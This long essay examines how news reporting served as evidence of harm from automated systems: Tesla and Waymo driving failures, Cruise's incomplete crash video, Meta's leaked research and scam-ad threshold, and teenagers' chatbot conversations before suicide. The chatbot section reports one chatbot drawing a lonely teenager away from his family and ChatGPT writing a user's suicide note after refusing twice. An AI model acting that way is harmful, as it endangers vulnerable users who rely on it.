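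Fraunhofer could check only whether the files were genuine, not whether the complaints in them were accurate. A driver who presses the wrong pedal may sincerely report that the car accelerated by itself. The files are better evidence of what customers told Tesla and how it handled their complaints than of how often its cars malfunctioned.

### A case already open

NHTSA had started its own investigation before any of these. In August 2021 the agency opened a case on 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas had driven into vehicles at emergency scenes, many of which were marked by flashing lights or road cones. It had identified the crashes itself, according to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). In June 2022, a year before the *Post*'s count, it upgraded the case to a fuller engineering analysis.

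The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that the agency set aside 489 of them, some because another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. About half the crashes in this collection therefore didn't fit the defect under investigation, which is a strong reason for caution about similar raw totals like the *Post*'s. But setting a crash aside did not clear Tesla. In 131 cases the agency couldn't tell what had happened, and it put another 75 in a separate category for crashes involving Full Self-Driving.

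Of the 467 remaining crashes, 211 were frontal collisions, which killed 14 people in total. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these collisions to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA separately examined drivers' actions in 135 crashes and found that 82 percent of the drivers braked in the last second or not at all, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency concluded that Autopilot made drivers too confident and did too little to keep them alert.

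On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed its case the following April and immediately opened another to find out whether the update had worked.

The reporting deserves little credit for this recall. NHTSA had been investigating the problem for almost two years when *Handelsblatt* and the *Post* published, and it attributed the recall to its crash analysis, its vehicle tests and its talks with Tesla in late 2023. The *Journal*'s investigation came out seven months after the recall. NHTSA did list media reports as a source for individual crashes, so ordinary local news coverage was a small part of its evidence. The 2023 stories may also have made delay more embarrassing, though nothing in NHTSA's published summary shows this.

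The reporting order has also led to federal cases without help from the press. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, citing the companies' crash reports, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In August 2025, it began auditing whether Tesla had been filing those reports on time.

The reporters mostly added to what the public knew. NHTSA had released little about its findings before April 2024, so drivers who wanted to know how Autopilot failed depended on the *Post* and *Handelsblatt*. The *Journal* also offered a different diagnosis from NHTSA's, though both could be right about different crashes. NHTSA focused on inattentive drivers, which led to stronger warnings, while the *Journal* focused on Tesla's reliance on cameras, a problem that warnings can't fix.

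In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, who was standing beside a parked car. Her family sued in 2021, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

The *Post* had published an article in 2023 about what appears to be the same crash. Tesla objected in its reply, *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, that the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed limit Autopilot had set, and had admitted that driving safely was his responsibility. The jury heard similar arguments and put most, but not all, of the blame on the driver. The family sued two years before the article, so the *Post* cannot have prompted the case. Their lawyers could also demand evidence from Tesla through the court, which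 a newspaper cannot do.

### What Cruise left out

Video can be more persuasive than a crash report, but reporters may see only the part a company selects. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet and critically injuring her.

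Cruise's leaders and more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the later report by Cruise's outside lawyers. Reporters did not know, and the video Cruise showed them left out the dragging because the company was preoccupied with establishing that a human driver had hit the woman first. "We have no obligation to share anything with the press," a Cruise spokesperson wrote in an internal message quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the company never corrected the account it had given the media.

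Cruise planned to play officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud. In some meetings the video did not play properly, and two people who had seen it told Bloomberg that the dragging was easy to miss. Some of the staff Cruise sent to explain the crash learned about the dragging only while watching the video with the officials.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the state's Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permission too. Cruise's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

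That conclusion calls for some caution because Cruise paid for the review. The Justice Department was already investigating when the lawyers' findings came out (Liedtke, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Early news coverage did not lead to these consequences and may have helped Cruise by spreading an account in which the robotaxi was mainly a victim of someone else's driving. The officials had the power to demand the complete footage and to stop the cars from operating when they felt misled. A reporter who receives a clip from a company can ask when the recording starts and ends, and can report a refusal to answer.

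### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

A bystander's phone video was the first public evidence that Waymo's cars mishandled school buses. On 22 September 2025, one of its driverless cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so other traffic had to wait. The local station WXIA-TV aired video of the incident that month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

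NHTSA opened a case on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" in the form's field for what prompted the investigation. The agency had no other incident on file. The link to the press is clearer here than for any consequence in the Tesla or Cruise cases.

The Atlanta video also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its own buses. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any trouble with Waymo. But by late October the district had found 12 violations in the footage and written to Waymo to demand a fix.

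Waymo traced the fault to a software release from August. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses. After the release, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it forward. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction and finished installing it on 17 November, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

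On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin school district (Austin ISD) that it had updated the software. Two weeks later the district replied that it had now recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, five of them since Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove on while a student was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while school buses were running. The local broadcaster KXAN obtained the videos and the emails between the two sides, and its report, carried as NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, made the dispute public. On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

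KXAN's report cannot have caused Waymo's correction, which was finished before the report came out. The Atlanta coverage is more likely to have contributed, since it prompted both the federal case and the district's search. Waymo says its monitoring identified the first known event, also on 22 September, and that its engineers studied the problem in October. That may be true, but the company decided on the correction 13 days after NHTSA had opened its case and one day after the district's letter. Credit for the correction should probably go jointly to the person who filmed the bus, the station that aired the video and the district that counted the violations.

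When KXAN checked again in January 2026, Waymo's cars were still passing school buses after the recall, and the district put the total at 24, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, opened a case that month after the district's reports.

One of the new incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

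On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

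### Crashes per million miles

The main objection to nearly all of this journalism is that it counts crashes without counting miles. Suppose one company's cars have 60 crashes in 120 million miles and another's have 12 crashes in 6 million miles. The second company's cars crash four times as often per mile (2 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.5), but the first company would get the worse headline because its cars had five times as many crashes.

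Dividing by miles isn't enough if the miles differ. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than motorways, and people use driver assistance heavily on motorways. In this invented example, a system crashes 20 percent more often than human drivers on both kinds of road:

| | Human drivers | Assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| City crashes per million miles | 4.0 | 4.8 |
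| Share of miles on motorways | 50% | 90% |
| Overall crashes per million miles | 2.5 | 1.56 |

The system has a higher crash rate than human drivers in every setting, but its overall rate is 38 percent lower because it does most of its driving where crashes are rare. A carmaker that published only the bottom row would mislead its customers, even though the figures were accurate.

Both sides of a comparison must also count the same kinds of crashes. Tesla's published crash rates typically cover only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's rate with the rate for all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look much safer than they are.

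Waymo has a better basis for comparison than Tesla, since it owns its cars and knows every mile they drive. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. A difference that large is hard to explain by road type alone. The count also includes crashes that other people caused. Electrek has noted that many robotaxis in crash reports were standing still when a human driver hit them from behind, so a raw count can overstate how often robotaxis cause crashes.

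Still, Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human rate for the places where its cars operate. The comparison is also weak evidence about deaths. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about one death over that distance, so a record of none or two would not show whether Waymo's cars were safer.

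The school bus violations need another denominator, the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. If its cars met 1,000 of them in Austin that autumn, 19 violations would be a failure rate of 1.9 percent. If they met 10,000, the rate would be 0.19 percent. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for this number. Austin's school district had sent out more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August, so people break this law often. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said after the update that it believed its cars did better than humans around school buses, but nobody outside the company can check this claim without knowing how many buses its cars met.

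Yet a single incident can reveal more about a driverless fleet than about human drivers. One person driving past a stopped school bus tells us almost nothing about the next driver, but Waymo's cars were running the same software, so a fault in one was likely to be in the others. NHTSA reasoned this way when it opened an investigation based on one video. The cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened already, and camera footage from Austin confirmed that they had.

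Waymo reported no collisions from the software fault, so its cars could keep passing school buses for weeks without the problem showing up in crash rates.

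## Leaked documents and moderators' accounts as evidence on content moderation

Social media companies in the United States don't have to report moderation mistakes to a federal agency the way carmakers report crashes. Outsiders can see that a harmful post stayed up, but not why. Reporters have therefore relied on employees who copied internal documents and contract workers who described the job of reviewing posts.

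### How platforms rank and remove content

A social network uses some software to decide which posts to show and other software to decide which to remove. The ranking software predicts how likely a user is to like, share or comment on each available post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the user's feed.

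The removal software relies on classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to recognise a type of content, such as nudity or fraud. A classifier scores each new post or advertisement, and the score often represents the probability that it breaks a rule. The company sets thresholds for these scores. For example, the system might delete everything that scores above 95 percent, send posts between 70 and 95 percent to human moderators, and leave the rest alone unless users complain.

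Moderators can review only a small part of what people post, so platforms decide most cases by comparing an AI system's score with a threshold. A higher threshold leaves more harmful material online but removes less innocent material. Users never see the scores or the thresholds.

### The Facebook Files

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing the "Facebook Files", a series about Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following month. The source was Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied tens of thousands of internal documents. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Facebook hits back at WSJ for 'deliberate mischaracterisations' in investigative series*, the newspaper's material included research reports, online discussions among staff and drafts of presentations to senior management. A finished study is better evidence of what the company knew than one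 employee's comment on a message board.

The first story concerned XCheck, a programme Facebook had created to double-check its decisions about celebrities, politicians and journalists. *Time* explained that in practice it let many of them avoid moderation. It covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and most of the content it flagged got no further review, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*. Company documents are about the best possible evidence for a finding like this, because it concerns the company's own rules and needs little interpretation.

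The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, had already asked about XCheck. In October 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and in December 2022 it recommended more than 30 changes. The *Journal* deserves considerable credit for that review, because the board had not known how large the programme was.

Another story dealt with Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking algorithm to favour "meaningful social interactions". Bernoff explained in *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict* that in practice this meant giving extra weight to shares, comments and emoji reactions. An emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Suppose 200 people like a post about a local park, while 20 people like a post about immigration and 60 give it an angry face. On these weights alone,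 the first post earns 200 points and the second 320, even though fewer than half as many people responded to it.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that the head of BuzzFeed had warned Facebook in 2018 that the most divisive material was going viral. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes staff proposed. Outside researchers had already suspected much of this, and Nieman Lab pointed to a 2019 report that found divisive topics doing well after Facebook's change to its platform. The leaked documents added proof that employees had also seen the problem and told their managers.

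### What the Instagram research showed

The story with the largest consequences, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), described three years of internal research on Instagram, which Facebook owns. The company's researchers had used focus groups, diaries and surveys. Some of the surveys covered tens of thousands of people, and the researchers could compare their answers with records of what they saw on the app. One 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to another presentation, 13 percent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts and 6 percent of American ones traced those thoughts to Instagram.

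The slide about one in three girls is easy to misread because the figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. If half of all teenage girls had such problems, the figure would be about 16 percent of all girls. That would still be many people, since about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram every day. The research also relied heavily on teenagers' own explanations of why they felt bad, and those explanations may be wrong. Two of the company's researchers told the *Journal* that causality was unclear in some findings and that some samples were small.

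In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotes and argued that research on social media and well-being was far from settled. Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, added that one study covered 12 problems, and for every one except body image, teenage girls who struggled with it more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Instagram's head of public policy stood by the research but complained about the "negative light" in which the *Journal* had put it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

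These objections are fairly good on how much harm Instagram does, but they are a poor answer to the charge of secrecy. In August 2021 two senators asked Zuckerberg for the company's research on young people's mental health. Wells and colleagues reported that Facebook sent back a six-page letter with none of its studies and called the research proprietary.

A genuine leaked document can prove that particular people in a company knew something by a certain date. But the source chose what to copy and the reporters chose what to quote, so readers can't tell from the document whether the selection is fair, and only the company can see the rest. Facebook could have answered the complaint about cherry-picking by releasing all its research on teenagers, but it published just two slide presentations from it, with its own notes disputing some of the wording.

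### From the leak to a $17 billion settlement

About two weeks after the Instagram story, Facebook paused its plans for a version of the app for children under 13. In May, 44 attorneys general (the chief legal officers of states and territories) had asked it to drop the idea, without success. The newspaper's reporting therefore probably determined at least the timing of the pause.

Haugen testified to a Senate committee in October. She said the company knew its products could harm young users and knew how to make them safer, but put profit first, according to *Meta, 29 states head to court in biggest test yet*. On 18 November 2021 a group of states announced an investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (California Attorney General's Office, 2021) linked the investigation to "recent reports" about Meta's own research.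 In *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2021), the state's attorney general cited his office's research, media accounts and testimony in Congress.

The states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed features that encouraged compulsive use by children, had misled the public about the risks and had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to resolve the case without a trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The trial opened on 18 August, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved it the same day. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

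News reports give very different numbers of states for this case, mostly because they describe different groups:

| Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| 42 | Attorneys general who sued in October 2023 |
| 33 | Those among the 42 who joined the main federal suit |
| 29 | States in the federal suit when it reached trial |
| 4 | States whose claims the jury was hearing: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey |
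| 47 | States in the main settlement |
| 51 | The 47 states plus the District of Columbia and three territories |
| 52 | The same 51 plus Texas, which settled separately |

The 2023 total comes from *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023). Besides the 33 attorneys general in the joint suit, eight sued in their own courts and Florida filed a federal suit alone, according to CNN (2023). *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists all 51 participants in the settlement. Meta (2026) counted 52 in an open letter, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler names Florida and New Mexico as the two states not in the settlement.

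Texas also accounts for most of the difference between the reported totals. The main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion and the Texas agreement more than $1 billion, so some headlines put the total at $18 billion. Only a little over $12 billion of the main sum is certain, according to CalMatters. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that the states will receive the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay a matching amount. Meta would pay even the full $17.1 billion over ten years, at an average of less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue per year.

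Under the settlement, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram by default, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., offer them a feed that isn't personalised, and hide the number of likes from them. Hiding likes may do little for teenagers. Facebook had tested it years earlier, and a presentation in the leaked research that got Meta into trouble reported no change in overall well-being. Executives introduced it as an option in 2021 anyway, partly because they expected the press and parents to approve.

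By the crediting test, the leak deserves much of the credit for the states' investigation. The attorneys general were already worried about children on Instagram, but they had not seen the research. They acted about nine weeks after the *Journal*'s story, and their announcements referred to the coverage. It is harder to divide that credit between the newspaper and its source. Haugen also gave documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, so officials would have had them even without the *Journal*. (Whistleblower laws gave Haugen some protection in going to the SEC.)

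The *Journal* helped to start the work that led to the settlement, but the states' lawyers did most of it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Filing a Federal Lawsuit Against Meta* (2023) quotes a *Journal* article on the company's interest in young users, but adds that much of the complaint relied on confidential material. Material that lawyers obtain themselves also helps correct any unfair selection by a leaker. By the time Meta settled, dozens of state offices had worked on the case for nearly five years.

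No one can yet say if the changes will last. Meta launched Instagram accounts for teenagers in 2024. In 2025, a former employee and four campaign groups examined 47 of Meta's safety features for teenagers and found that 60 percent were missing or didn't work as advertised, according to ABC News' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026). Meta called that report misleading. The settlement is firmer than a voluntary promise because courts can enforce it for ten years and an independent auditor will check compliance for the first five, according to Fortune (2026). But New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune that the deal was weaker than what his state had won at its own trial. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger protections, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

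### Scam advertisements and the 95 percent threshold

Jeff Horwitz, who had worked on the Facebook Files, later moved to Reuters. In November 2025 he published an investigation into fraudulent advertising, based on another set of Meta's internal documents. It was part of the work that won Horwitz and Engen Tham the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. The judges also recognised their coverage of AI manipulation, including Meta's rules for its chatbots. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the November 2025 article.

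In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to another document, users saw "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. Meta's apps had well over three billion daily users, so each person saw between four and five of these advertisements a day on average. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them.

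The documents also showed that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95 percent certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the certainty was lower but the advertiser still looked suspicious, Meta charged it higher rates. The company intended the surcharge to discourage scammers, but it also meant that Meta could earn more from an advertisement because it looked fraudulent.

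To see how much fraud such a threshold can let through, suppose a platform has 100,000 advertisers and its classifier's scores are accurate, so that 90 percent of advertisers with a score of 90 are fraudulent.

| Classifier's certainty of fraud | Advertisers | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| 80% to 95% | 2,000 | 1,760 | 240 |
| 50% to 80% | 3,000 | 1,950 | 1,050 |
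| Below 50% | 94,000 | 1,880 | 92,120 |

This platform has 6,560 fraudulent advertisers. With a 95 percent threshold, it bans 970 of them (about 15 percent) and 30 honest businesses. If it lowered the threshold to 80 percent, it would ban 2,730 fraudsters (about 42 percent) and 270 honest businesses. At 50 percent, it would ban 71 percent of the fraudsters but also 1,320 honest businesses.

A platform has a decent reason to be careful about bans, because a small shop that depends on Instagram for its customers could fail if it were banned by mistake. But Meta could respond to an advertiser with a score of 90 without banning it, for example by asking for proof of identity before running more of its ads. The actual number of advertisers in each score band, which would show how many scammers avoided a ban because of the threshold, is not public.

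Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of its approach to fraud. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate advertisements, and said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

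Stone's objection to the estimate may well be right. The documents mention successful efforts to reduce fraud, and the estimate is an unaudited projection that staff made to plan spending. But Meta disputes the number while withholding a better one, so its objection deserves little benefit of the doubt. The total for removals doesn't help Meta's case either, because one advertisement can appear on millions of screens before Meta takes it down. The exact percentage also has no bearing on the 95 percent rule, which Stone did not deny in his statement.

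Later that month two American senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asked the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC to investigate. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertisements and harm to children, citing the Reuters findings. The territory did not join the August 2026 settlement. The senators' request and the lawsuit both came quickly and referred to the reporting, so Reuters can claim a good deal of credit for them. It can claim less for any SEC action because, according to the leaked documents, the agency was already looking into financial scams on Meta's platforms.

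### What moderators described

The people who review posts usually work for contractors, under agreements that forbid them to discuss the job. In February 2019 Casey Newton of The Verge published *The Trauma Floor*, based on interviews with a dozen current and former moderators at a Phoenix office that the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook. They earned about $28,800 a year and spent their days reviewing videos of violence and abuse. Some described symptoms of trauma that lasted long after they left. In a second article that June, three former moderators at Cognizant's office in Tampa broke their confidentiality agreements to speak on the record.

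Moderators are good witnesses to their own pay, targets and treatment, particularly when many of them independently describe the same things. They know much less about how well the whole system works, because each of them sees only one queue. Those who agree to talk to a reporter may also be unhappier than their colleagues. The moderators Newton met when Facebook let him visit the Phoenix office described the job more favourably, but the company had arranged those meetings, so these moderators aren't a fair sample either.

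Facebook announced higher minimum pay for its American contractors in May 2019. In October, Cognizant said it would stop doing this kind of moderation work, which affected about 6,000 jobs. The timing suggests that The Verge's reporting contributed to both decisions. Cognizant's withdrawal also meant that some of the people whose conditions the articles had exposed lost their jobs.

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who had developed mental health problems. The settlement was mostly not a result of the reporting, because Selena Scola, a former moderator, had filed the lawsuit in September 2018, five months before the first article.

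Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported on similar work in Kenya in February 2022. Moderators in Nairobi who worked for the contractor Sama took home as little as $1.50 an hour, and Sama had dismissed one of them, Daniel Motaung, after he tried to organise his colleagues. Sama raised moderators' pay within weeks. Motaung sued Meta and Sama that May, and in January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. More than 180 moderators then sued over the loss of their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the country's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead.

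The pay rise is the easiest of these consequences to credit to *Time*, because Sama had known for years what it paid but raised wages only after the story. Motaung's dispute began in 2019, before the story.

Perrigo's next investigation, in January 2023, concerned the labelled examples that classifiers learn from. Sama's workers had read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama had ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early. It blamed a request from OpenAI for images that were illegal in the United States, and OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication. Some employees told *Time* that their managers had instead blamed bad publicity from the magazine's first story.

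## Chat logs, leaked rules and employees' accounts as evidence on chatbots

Usually only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, whereas a harmful post on Facebook appears in other people's feeds. The company keeps a copy of the conversation, which a court can order it to produce, and relatives may find one on a phone or laptop after the user dies. Reporters can test a chatbot themselves, but this doesn't show what responses other users received.

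Outsiders have occasionally been able to read large numbers of chats. In August 2025 the investigative site Digital Digging found that more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations still turned up in internet searches after OpenAI had tried to remove them, according to The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025). Users had made these conversations public through ChatGPT's sharing feature, so they aren't a fair sample of private chats.

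Reporters have had to rely on bereaved families, leaked rules and company employees to learn about people's conversations with chatbots. OpenAI can see far more of these conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people were reading users' prompts to help improve the company's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal details.

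### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported on the death that October in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, using the chat logs and interviews with Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia.

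Setzer had become attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he told it that he thought about suicide. At one point it replied that he mustn't talk like that. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it urged him to come. Garcia takes that reply as encouragement to die, but the program may have been continuing a love story without connecting his words to his earlier messages about suicide. That wouldn't excuse the company, since a service that loses track of a child's suicidal thoughts is also dangerous, but it would be a different fault and would need a different fix.

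Some of the replies attributed to characters in Character.AI's logs may be the user's own writing, because the company let users rewrite them. It said that Setzer had written some of the most sexually explicit ones himself.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His father found the ChatGPT conversations on Adam's phone. Kashmir Hill, who had earlier reported the Clearview and Robert Williams stories, wrote about Adam in *The New York Times* on 26 August 2025.

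The family gave parts of the transcripts to PolitiFact. In March 2025 Adam told the chatbot that it was his only friend, except perhaps for his brother. The chatbot said in a 384-word reply that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The reply is troubling even without any mention of suicide, because it gave a lonely teenager a reason to trust a program over his family.

Adam's parents allege in their legal complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. If they are right, the software could detect the danger, but OpenAI had not set it up to end the conversations or alert anyone.

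In court that November, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said that the complaint's excerpts lacked context, and it filed fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't check them. Meta had similarly accused reporters of cherry-picking its research on teenagers. OpenAI has a better reason for withholding the rest, though, because publishing everything Adam wrote in private could hurt his family further.

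### Lawsuits and product changes

Garcia sued Character.AI the day before Roose's story appeared, and the Raines sued OpenAI the day Hill's was published, so neither article prompted the corresponding lawsuit. On the day each company was sued, Character.AI announced new safety features for minors, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. Because the reporting and the litigation reached each company at almost the same time, outsiders cannot separate their effects.

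Character.AI announced its largest change in October 2025, when it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, citing both news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Reporters usually see excerpts that a family or its lawyers have chosen. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) probably makes the fairest use of a chat log among these cases. Laura Reiley gave NPR the whole log of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT, nearly 1,800 pages, and NPR showed it to a psychologist who specialises in suicide prevention. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, so they also had no legal claim to protect.

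Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had mostly used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes and editing cover letters. She had also told it to act as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt from Reddit. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her condition was.

When Rottenberg told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included professional help and a crisis line. It twice refused to write her suicide note. When she asked a third time, it wrote the note she left for her parents.

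The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist would have discussed the suicidal thoughts first and asked why she didn't want to tell anyone. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have confided in people close to her and might still be alive. That is plausible, but people hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before chatbots existed, and the log shows only what Rottenberg typed.

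OpenAI told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with help from mental health experts. In May 2026, three months before NPR's story, it added an option called Trusted Contact, which lets a user name a contact who must agree to the role. If the software detects talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and a small team reviews the situation. If the team finds a serious concern, the contact receives a short message without details of the chat.

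Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction. Users can avoid it by opening another account, and they could feel worse if a friend declines the invitation. OpenAI did not tell NPR how many people had switched it on.

### Whether the chatbot made a difference

None of the three logs shows whether the person would have died without the chatbot. The scale of ChatGPT's use makes this very hard to judge from individual cases. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this is about 1.35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

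Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would leave behind logs about their distress, so a determined reporter could find hundreds of heartbreaking conversations whether chatbots raised the risk of suicide, lowered it or left it unchanged. And if a chatbot persuades someone to call a crisis line, a reporter usually has no death to investigate.

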